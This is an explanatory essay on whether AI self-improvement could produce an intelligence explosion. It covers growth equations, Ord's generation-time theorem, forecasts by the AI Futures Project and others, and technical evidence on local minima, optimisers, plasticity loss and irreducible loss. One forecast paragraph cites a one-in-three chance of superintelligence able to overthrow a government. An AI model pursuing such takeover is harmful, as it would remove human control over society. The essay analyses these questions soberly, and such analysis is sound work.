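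The substitution L = CA also needs justification. If A measures how efficiently a model of a given ability runs, doubling A doubles the number of researchers, so the formula holds. If A measures training efficiency, raising it produces better researchers, not more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this improvement is worth a proportional increase in numbers, which they call potentially questionable. The improvement could be worth more, since even a great many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Ord points out that the equation strictly describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, and regards it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

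More seriously, the equation leaves out everything that research needs besides labour, including data, compute for experiments, and tasks that AI can't do. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments need compute in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. The equation also assumes that every improvement is available to the next researcher as soon as someone finds it.

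### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff had already put time into a model of this kind in 1985. Computing speeds were then doubling about every two years. Solomonoff supposed that AI took over the work of making computers faster, so that each doubling of speed also doubled the speed of the researchers. The first doubling would take two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on:

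2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

This model has p = 2 in the growth equation. It assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that improvements don't get harder to find. Both assumptions are optimistic, but the model has a problem even if they hold. Its twentieth doubling takes two minutes, and in that time the AI researchers would have to invent a faster chip, make it and move onto it.

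Hans Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if their speed doesn't double with each generation. If the first generation takes two years and the nth works n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit. A hundred generations then take about ten years, and a million take about 29.

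### Ord's correction

Ord generalises this into a criticism of the growth equation. An AI system helps to build the next one in steps, each of which takes some time, and Ord calls the length of a trip round the loop the generation time. Take p = 2 with k = 1 and a starting level of 1. In the continuous equation A is infinite after one year. If each improvement instead takes a full year to reach the researchers, the rule is

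A_(n+1) = A_n + A_n²

and A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the first five years. This is much faster than exponential growth. But A is finite in every year and always will be, since a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity. The same holds for any rule that gives a finite gain per step, if the steps never get shorter than some fixed length.

The general result is a theorem about two sums. Let T_n be the length of the nth trip round the loop and ΔA_n the gain from it. Ord proves that A goes to infinity in finite time if and only if

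Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n is infinite

For A to reach infinity in a finite time, infinitely many trips around the loop have to fit into that time, and their gains have to add up to more than any finite number. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the generation time shrinks as 1/n and every trip multiplies A by 2^A, which soon gives numbers too long to write down. A still never reaches infinity in finite time, because the sum of 1/n grows without limit. In the second, the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth trip adds only 1/n to A, but A reaches infinity after about 101 units of time.

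The doubling time, which forecasters usually track, is therefore a poor guide to whether growth is heading for infinity. In the yearly example, A multiplies by 1,807 in the fifth year, which is an average doubling time of about 34 days. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero even though the generation time never changes. Similarly, Fermi's reactor and a faster one had the same return per generation and differed only in how long a generation took.

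Ord knows of nobody in this debate who believes that AI will become infinitely capable. The practical question is when the acceleration stops, and the theorem suggests that it could stop well before AI runs out of possible improvements. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a tiny part of what makes a good AI researcher, so gains from rewriting it should run out quickly unless the model improves too. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

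Training time is the most obvious limit on how quickly AI systems could improve their own software, since a training run can now last three months or more. Forethought responds that more efficient algorithms also shorten training, so each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Researchers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one. Chan and colleagues think both approaches could help but find no direct evidence of how much.

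Suppose that each pass through the loop raises A by 50% and takes half as long as the previous one, down to a minimum of one month.

| Trip | Length in months | Growth per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 6 | 2.25 times |
| 3 | 3 | 5.1 times |
| 4 | 1.5 | 26 times |
| 5 and later | 1 | 130 times |

Without the floor, A would become infinite after two years. With it, growth accelerates for nearly two years and then becomes exponential, with A multiplying by 130 each year.

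In the rough pattern Ord expects, growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as A approaches some maximum. If each trip adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed proportion, the fast phase is linear, which would be close to what Lambert predicts for lossy self-improvement, but much quicker. Ord emphasises that a change of pace alone could be dangerous, because research at ten times its former speed would produce a decade of progress every year.

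### Why a finite record cannot settle the matter

One might hope to find out which case holds by measuring how fast A grows at different levels of A. The difficulty is that the answer depends on levels that nobody has reached. For any continuous rule dA/dt = f(A), the time it takes A to go from its present value A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

and this can be finite or infinite whatever f does over the range that researchers have observed.

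If f(A) = A ln A, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Over a narrow range, the function looks like a power of A with an exponent of 1 + 1/ln A. Someone who measured it around A = 22,000 would get p = 1.1 and, using the standard equation, would predict that A would become infinite by a definite date. The exponent falls as A grows, but only to 1.05 by the time A reaches 485 million, and rough measurements could easily miss that change. The function is plausible for AI research. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes more productive with the logarithm of their number because they learn from one another's results, the result is A ln A. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to powers above 1 because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

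Rising growth rates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. After a year of this pattern, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value, but it would never become infinite, however long the pattern continued. The early months are also compatible with a distant ceiling, as is the start of a logistic curve.

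The choice of measure can also make a limited improvement look unlimited. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right averages one mistake per hundred tasks, and a system that gets 99.9% right averages one per thousand. At 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, but the success rate has only reached its maximum. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, because a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks tested but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

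Measurement is still useful, because an estimate of p above 1 is some evidence for acceleration and one below 1 is some evidence against it. Ord suggests also looking at how the exponent is changing and how far generation times can fall, and proposes that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. That seems sensible, because a company knows how long it takes to train a model, whereas there is no agreed unit for A. Chan and colleagues caution that economists have tested these equations on technologies that grew by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would involve much faster growth.

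### Forecasts

Arguments for acceleration have often included a predicted date. Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his forecast was about when the process would begin, so its failure doesn't bear directly on what happens afterwards.

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed record of any current forecaster. In its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. By February 2026, progress looked slower than the scenario's measurable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put it at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland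 and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%.

The group then shortened its timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, shortened the timelines slightly again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, shortened them much more. In it, everyone in the group expects that an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI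 will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which they convert into a pace 1.7 times what it would be without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. An error of that size justifies revising the forecast, but it is also a reason to trust the model less, and they have not yet established where it went wrong. METR's estimate is also loose, since METR would not be surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

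Parts of the November forecast do not depend on acceleration. One of the group's methods extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and predicts full automation of research by the end of 2027. Another extrapolates from employees' reports of how much AI helps them and predicts mid-2028. Chan and colleagues get a similar date from METR's time horizons, which on recent trends would reach research projects of several months by mid-2028. The growth equation matters more for what happens after research is automated, and so for the chance that AI surpasses experts at everything within months of that point.

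Other estimates from the same month vary widely. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, expects superintelligence by 2030 and defends that date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

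Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about software in a discussion of November 27, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that, with fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data, AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude before the feedback died out, and gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Neither has a measurement that would settle the question, but they agree that even the lower figure is high enough to call for a serious plan.

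Their predictions for 2027 differ much more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry about as fast as a person.

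## Whether training gets stuck in a poor local minimum

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far better software could take AI on a fixed stock of chips. Better software would not take AI far if gradient descent usually settled in poor local minima, because an AI doing research would train its successors by the same method people use now. This worry is old. Sun and colleagues quote Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert complaining, in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, that other researchers "speak as though becoming trapped on local maxima were rarely a serious problem". (A maximum of a score is a minimum of a loss.) Minsky and Papert expected the difficulty to grow with the number of inputs. According to *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), this fear was one reason many researchers used to prefer support vector machines, which have a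 convex training problem.

### Saddle points in many dimensions

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argue that a network with many parameters meets saddle points far more often than bad minima. At a point where the slope is zero, the loss can curve up or down in each of n perpendicular directions, n being the number of parameters. The point is a minimum only if no direction curves down. If the n signs were independent tosses of a fair coin, all of them would point up with probability

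P = (1/2)ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ

If each direction at a flat point were independently as likely to curve up as down, the chance that all of them curve up, making the point a local minimum, would be one in two for one parameter, about one in a thousand for ten, and 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a hundred. In a network with a billion parameters, practically every flat point would have at least one direction that lowers the loss.

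Real networks do not meet the assumption that the coin tosses are fair and independent. The coins can't be fair at a global minimum, where no direction curves down, and they are presumably biased at points with almost as low a loss. The tosses aren't independent either, because the n curvatures are the eigenvalues of one matrix, the Hessian, whose entries all depend on the same weights and data. Some directions also don't curve at all. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving the weights leading out leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction.

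Bray and Dean studied random functions with Gaussian statistics and found that the share of downward directions at a flat point rises with the loss. In such functions, flat points with a high loss are almost all saddles, and almost all local minima have a loss close to that of the global minimum. To test whether networks behave like this, Dauphin and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken images from two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They located flat points with Newton's method, which tends to converge to saddles. The share of downward directions did rise with the loss, but the curvatures did not follow the theoretical distribution exactly, and a large number were close to zero.

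Those near-zero curvatures matter because gradient descent leaves a saddle more slowly when the loss curves down less sharply. Near the saddle x² − y², a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies y by 1.02 at every step, so y takes about 700 steps to grow from a millionth to 1. If the downward curvature is a hundred times weaker, as in x² − 0.01y², it takes about 69,000 steps. Anyone watching the loss during that time might well conclude that training had reached a minimum.

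It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models, which are much larger than the networks in the 2014 experiment. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that after early training, most of the curvature is upward and the remaining downward curvature is weak. The coin-tossing picture therefore poorly describes the regions where large networks spend most of their training. The part of the argument that still holds is the link between a high loss and the existence of a direction that reduces it.

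### What theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have also tried to prove that bad minima are absent, and for some networks they succeeded. The cleanest case is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between. Sun and colleagues give the smallest example, a network with two weights whose loss is

(vw − 1)²

The loss (1 − vw)² is non-convex, but every local minimum is global. Its gradient is zero only where vw = 1, where the loss is zero, and at v = w = 0, where the loss is 1. The pointv = w = 0 is a saddle, because moving to v = w = 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.98, while moving to v = 0.1, w = −0.1 raises it to 1.02. Kawaguchi proved that every local minimum is also global for linear networks of any depth with a squared loss, provided that no row of the input or output data is a linear combination of the others. Engineers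 rarely use deep linear networks because they can only compute linear functions.

Researchers have proved that gradient descent reaches a global minimum in nonlinear networks that are wide enough, but the difficulty is the width required. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) reports that the proofs available at the time needed a number of neurons that grows at least as the sixth power of the number of training examples. A thousand examples would need roughly 10¹⁸ neurons.

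Liang and colleagues get a stronger conclusion from a smaller change. They take any network f that sorts inputs into two classes and add one exponential neuron to its output:

f̃(x) = f(x) + a exp(w·x + b)

They also add a penalty of λa²/2 to the loss. They prove that every local minimum of the new loss is a global minimum, and that a = 0 at each one, so the extra neuron does nothing and the original network has the lowest loss it can have. This holds if the original network can classify all the training examples correctly, and if the loss is smooth and reaches its minimum once an example is classified correctly by a large enough margin.

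The trick works because a small exponential term changes the loss in proportion to a, while the penalty grows only as a². If the term lowers the loss by 0.1 per unit of a and λ = 1, setting a to 0.1 reduces the loss by about 0.01 and adds a penalty of 0.005. So a point where the neuron could still lower the loss is not a local minimum.

Adding one neuron doesn't solve the training problem, because the theorem describes local minima but doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches one. The loss can instead keep falling, ever more slowly, towards a value above the global minimum while the weights grow without limit. Sun and colleagues treat such paths to infinity as a separate problem that requires further changes to the loss.

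### Where bad minima exist

Bad local minima are easy to construct with ReLU, a widely used activation function (the nonlinear step that each neuron applies to its input). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, the loss (1 − ReLU(w))², with a single weight w, is zero at w = 1. At every negative w, the loss is 1 and the slope is zero, so gradient descent that starts at w = −1 never moves.

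Smooth activation functions and wide networks do not rule out such cases, though many researchers hoped they would. Ding and colleagues showed that for almost any nonlinear activation function, and for a network of any depth and width with at least two neurons in its last hidden layer, some training data produce a bad local minimum. Their result disproves a classical theorem that seemed to rule out bad minima in networks with one hidden layer and at least as many neurons as training examples. They had first tried to prove that there were no bad minima, and their proof worked for one or two training examples but failed at three, where bad minima begin to occur.

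In its most general form, the counterexample requires the number of training examples to be much larger than the square of the input's dimension. It also requires specially chosen outputs, and randomly drawn outputs would have zero probability of being suitable. For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and a single input, however, Ding and colleagues found bad minima for a range of outputs that has positive probability.

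The positive and negative theorems can both be true because they cover different things. Kawaguchi's networks are linear, Liang and colleagues change the loss, and the results on very wide networks follow descent from its starting point without saying anything about minima that it never visits. A bad minimum may also be easier to leave than its name suggests. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with the loss

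F(v, w) = (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)²

At v = 1, w = 1 the loss is 1, and no small change lowers it, so this is a local minimum. The global minimum is zero, for example at v = −8, w = 2. If w increases to 1.1, the loss rises to 1.0025, but decreasing v from there lowers it steadily, reaching zero at v = −800. Mathematicians have proved a similar property for many wide networks, the absence of "bad valleys", which means that from any point some path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill.

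Gradient descent doesn't necessarily take that path. After the nudge to w = 1.1, the slope is about twenty times as steep along w as along v, so descent mostly pushes w back to 1. The theorems therefore don't establish how often ordinary training gets stuck, which can only be determined by experiment.

### Networks that fit noise

The best-known experiment is by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object, and replaced the labels with random ones, so a network could lower its loss only by memorising the label of each image. Standard networks did this perfectly, with few changes to the training procedure. On new images they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. If gradient descent can find a global minimum even for random labels,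 poor local minima are not much of an obstacle for networks of that kind.

In 2018 two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, trained the same image network twice from different random starting points and measured the loss along paths between the two results. The loss is high on the straight line between them, but both groups found curved paths along which it stays almost as low as at the ends. Garipov's group found that a path with a single bend is enough. Separately trained networks therefore seem to lie in one connected region of low loss rather than in separate valleys, at least in image recognition.

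The random-label experiment also shows why a network can reach a global minimum of the training loss and still do poorly on new images. Suppose someone trains a large network on 50,000 correctly labelled images and 50,000 mislabelled ones until it fits them all. Its loss on the correctly labelled half is then practically the lowest possible, but it would do worse on new images than a network trained only on that half. Many settings of the parameters reach this minimum, so they have the same training loss even when they perform differently on new images.

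Language models provide a less artificial example. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. Muon lowers the pre-training loss faster than AdamW, the long-time standard. But with enough pre-training data, the AdamW models are better after fine-tuning, and for larger models the reversal comes at fewer tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the gap between a model's score for the correct token and its scores for wrong ones, measured relative to the spread of the wrong scores. The larger this relative gap, the more fine-tuning can disturb the model before it makes mistakes.

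### Stopping before any minimum

The image networks in these experiments had more parameters than training examples, which allowed them to memorise everything. Language models usually have several tokens of text for every parameter instead, and developers stop training them when a larger model would be a better use of the computation, even though a longer run would still lower the loss. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the lowest loss at 9.6 tokens per parameter with the optimiser Adam and 7.4 with Muon. An earlier, widely used rule recommends about 20.

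A formula that Volkova and colleagues fitted to their own training runs gives an idea of how much is left:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. With the values for AdamW, a model with a billion parameters has a loss of about 2.42 after 30 billion tokens, 2.39 after 60 billion and 2.36 after 200 billion. The loss keeps falling, though more slowly, as one would expect if a run had ended early rather than become stuck in a local minimum.

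### What a better optimiser saves

If AdamW often got trapped, a better optimiser should reach losses that AdamW cannot reach however long it runs. The better optimiser should just reach the same losses sooner if AdamW is merely slow. Work on Muon provides the most evidence on this.

AdamW adjusts each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, while Muon works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix update can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength. Muon keeps the directions and makes the strengths about equal, so an update with strengths 10, 1 and 0.1 becomes one with strengths close to 1, 1 and 1. Directions in which the loss changes slowly get larger steps than they otherwise would.

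The developers of the Kimi models reported in 2025 that Muon needed only about half as much computation as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that such figures were largely due to badly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in one popular AdamW recipe made it twice as fast. Compared with a carefully tuned AdamW, Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that decline continued, the advantage would disappear long before models reached frontier size.

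Qiu and colleagues dispute the decline. When they scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) with the network's width, the speed-up stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling, it quickly disappeared. The result is so sensitive because the loss falls very slowly with computation C, roughly as C^(−0.05). A 2% difference in loss therefore corresponds to about 2%/0.05 = 40% in computation, so a slightly wrong setting can hide the whole advantage.

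*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier sceptical benchmark, takes a similar view and attributes the shrinking gain to standard weight decay. Holding the overall size of each weight matrix and of its updates constant instead gives Muon a 20–30% speed-up over the weight-decay baselines on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

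Fewer controlled comparisons exist at larger sizes. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models at NVIDIA with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any one token. Muon still reached a lower loss than AdamW. Its lead was clearest with very large batches, up to 100 million tokens per step, where AdamW deteriorated. The largest Muon model averaged higher than its AdamW counterpart on coding tests (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower in mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). Some developers have switched to Muon, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it.

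Training on fewer tokens also doesn't always take less time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language at equal training time because Muon's calculations took up more than half of that time. Those were small experiments with a reference implementation. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced Muon's overhead per step to below 10%.

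This evidence suggests that AdamW is slow rather than stuck in a poor local minimum. Volkova and colleagues express each optimiser's advantage over AdamW as a multiplier on the data. Muon does as well as AdamW would with 1.4 times as much data in one family of models and 2.1 times as much in another. The equivalent multiplier on the number of parameters is close to 1. So within the range they tested, AdamW can catch up by training for longer.

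They also explain why some comparisons make Muon seem to lower the irreducible loss itself. When they fitted the formula to each optimiser separately, the irreducible loss came out at 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon. But removing a single run changed the fitted numbers considerably, because a change in one could offset a change in another. A formula with the same irreducible loss and exponents for every optimiser more than halved the error in predicting a larger model's loss. This is only indirect evidence that the optimisers share an irreducible loss, because the formula assumes it.

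An optimiser that made the scaling curve steeper would matter more for self-improvement than one that reduced computation by a fixed factor, because its advantage would grow with scale. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found that an improved version of Muon needed half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same loss, but that the scaling exponents for AdamW, Muon and the improved Muon were nearly identical, at around 0.05. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) found that the exponent in a simplified mathematical model of learning rose from 0.12 with gradient descent to 0.31 with a much more elaborate method. They leave open whether this carries over to large language models, and the measurements so far suggest that it doesn't.

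Optimisers could still be made faster. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu and Kakade, 2025) tested full Gauss–Newton, which takes far more account of the curvature of the loss than standard optimisers do but needs too much compute for ordinary use. On models with up to 150 million parameters, it needed 5.4 times fewer steps than Muon or the related method SOAP. If an AI system doing research found an efficient approximation, training would take considerably less compute, though this would be a one-time gain.

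These comparisons can't rule out that every optimiser falls short in the same way, because the optimisers all search locally and nobody knows the global minimum for a large language model. But the failure would have to be very regular, since getting trapped by bad luck should produce more varied results than those observed. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which identical networks with different starting points reached similar performance, and the loss of language models follows smooth formulas across model sizes.

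### Loss of plasticity

After long training, a network may also become worse at learning anything new, an effect known as loss of plasticity. This way of getting stuck matters more for a system that keeps training itself. It differs from forgetting, in which the network loses what it had already learned, and from self-play that settles on exploitable strategies, where the weakness comes from the choice of opponents.

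Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then started again with fresh text, for up to 48 rounds. After every round, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They discarded each copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

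At first, experience with other languages helped most of the models. The largest one improved on its first Vietnamese result by more than 1.5%. Eventually, every model got worse. The decline began right after the first round for the two smallest models and after the seventh for a model with 83 million parameters. The effects are small, at most a few per cent over hundreds of billions of tokens.

The start of the decline follows a rough power law:

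T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

P is the number of parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning begins to worsen. Doubling P multiplies T by only about 1.8. The table applies the formula, with its unrounded exponent of 0.8269, to larger models.

| Parameters | Tokens before the decline | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 314 million (largest tested) | 0.7 trillion | 2,200 |
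| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 70 billion | 60 trillion | 860 |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion | 540 |

The last row extrapolates to more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, so it deserves little trust. The second and third rows have some outside support. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Springer and others, in which models with 1 billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, while models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent problem at that point.

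If the formula is even roughly right, a single training run with about 20 tokens per parameter ends long before loss of plasticity becomes a problem. A system that kept training the same network for years would eventually reach the limit, and a larger network would reach it sooner relative to its size. Networks can also lose plasticity without constant changes of subject. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest sizes of model, up to 27 million parameters, on a fixed mixture of all eight languages, and these models also lost plasticity, although the 27-million-parameter model took longer to fall below its starting point (475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion).

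Nobody has found a single cause. In one model, more than 95% of the neurons in the eighth layer had become almost inactive, but the model with the most severe decline showed no steady increase in inactive neurons. The weights tended to grow, though their growth did not track the decline. Restarting the optimiser for each language did not prevent the decline, so the problem must lie in the weights.

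Researchers have proposed remedies for loss of plasticity, such as resetting inactive neurons, adding noise to the weights or using stronger weight decay. Han and colleagues found in 2026 that stronger weight decay can preserve plasticity even though it worsens the pre-training loss. A self-improving system that evaluated its training only by that loss would reject stronger weight decay.

Training a new network from scratch removes the loss of plasticity, and AI companies already do this when they train a new base model. The problem would most harm a system that tried to avoid full training runs by repeatedly upgrading an existing model. That system would still need a full run from time to time, which would lengthen the time between generations but not limit what the next network can learn.

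## How low the prediction loss can go

Even a perfect optimiser can't push the prediction loss below the irreducible loss, a floor that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself.

### Entropy and divergence

Let p be the true probability of each possible next token after some stretch of text, and q the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

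−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p for every token. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy.

Suppose a sentence continues with "tea" half the time, and with "coffee" and "water" a quarter of the time each. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.04 nats. This is the entropy of the distribution, and no model can have a lower average loss here, because the next word is still uncertain even when the probabilities are right. A model that gives each drink a third has a loss of 1.10. A model that gives tea 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a loss of 1.26, which is worse than giving all three the same probability,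 even though tea is the most common.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* that even an omniscient algorithm, which knows the process that generates the data, has a loss above zero. They call any loss beyond that minimum reducible error and bound it by two terms, one that shrinks with more data and one that shrinks with a larger model.

The floor applies only to text the model has not seen, because a network can memorise its training text, as the image networks memorised random labels.

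### Where Kaplan's curves cross

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted curves that had no floor. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters N, of the amount of data D and of the computation C. For parameters the curve was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

so doubling N multiplied the loss by 0.95. A curve of this kind eventually reaches any loss above zero, however small. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off, but they knew that it had to come because language has some entropy.

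To guess where their scaling laws would fail, Kaplan and colleagues compared two of their own results. When they used computation (C) as efficiently as possible, the loss fell as C^(−0.050). But they estimated that most extra computation should go into larger models, so the amount of data (D) would grow only as about C^0.26. When data was the limit, the loss fell as D^(−0.095), so data growing that slowly would allow a decline of only about C^(−0.03). The first curve would eventually drop below the lowest loss the data allowed, so the laws had to fail by the point where the two curves crossed. That point was at roughly 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens, 9 × 10²³ operations and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that Transformers would reach their best performance there and that 1.7 nats might be the entropy of language. They warned that the numbers could be off by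 an order of magnitude in either direction.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that data and model size should grow in equal proportion, so that data grow as C^0.5, where C is computation. Kaplan's data curve then allows the loss to fall as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the C^(−0.050) of his computation curve, and the contradiction between the two nearly disappears. Chinchilla, the model they trained by this rule, had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about two-thirds of the computation at the point where Kaplan's curves cross. In their experiments, the curve of loss against computation bent slightly, as one would expect if the loss had a floor.

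Later estimates of the floor are fairly close to 1.7, though the reasoning behind that figure has held up less well. Some of this agreement must be luck, because loss per token depends on how the software splits text into tokens, and the later estimates come from other collections of text.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor into the formula, in the form that Volkova and colleagues later used to compare optimisers:

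L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which they describe as the "entropy of natural text". The second term is the loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the loss from training on limited data, which the network sees only once. From more than 400 models they estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, so the formula gives a loss of 1.94 nats. Training takes about 6ND operations, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes about 100 times the computation. The size term then falls to 0.04, the data term to 0.09, and the loss to 1.81 nats. This hundredfold increase in computation halves the distance to the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12 nats, and another hundredfold increase would halve it again.

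These constants turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by converting each point's colour into a loss, and fitted the formula again. Most of the mismatch between the published formula and the data came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rest arose because the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made it stop before it reached a minimum.

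| Constants | Floor E | Loss with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The new floor has a standard error of 0.03. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, just below the new floor, so under the new constants no amount of scaling would reach that loss.

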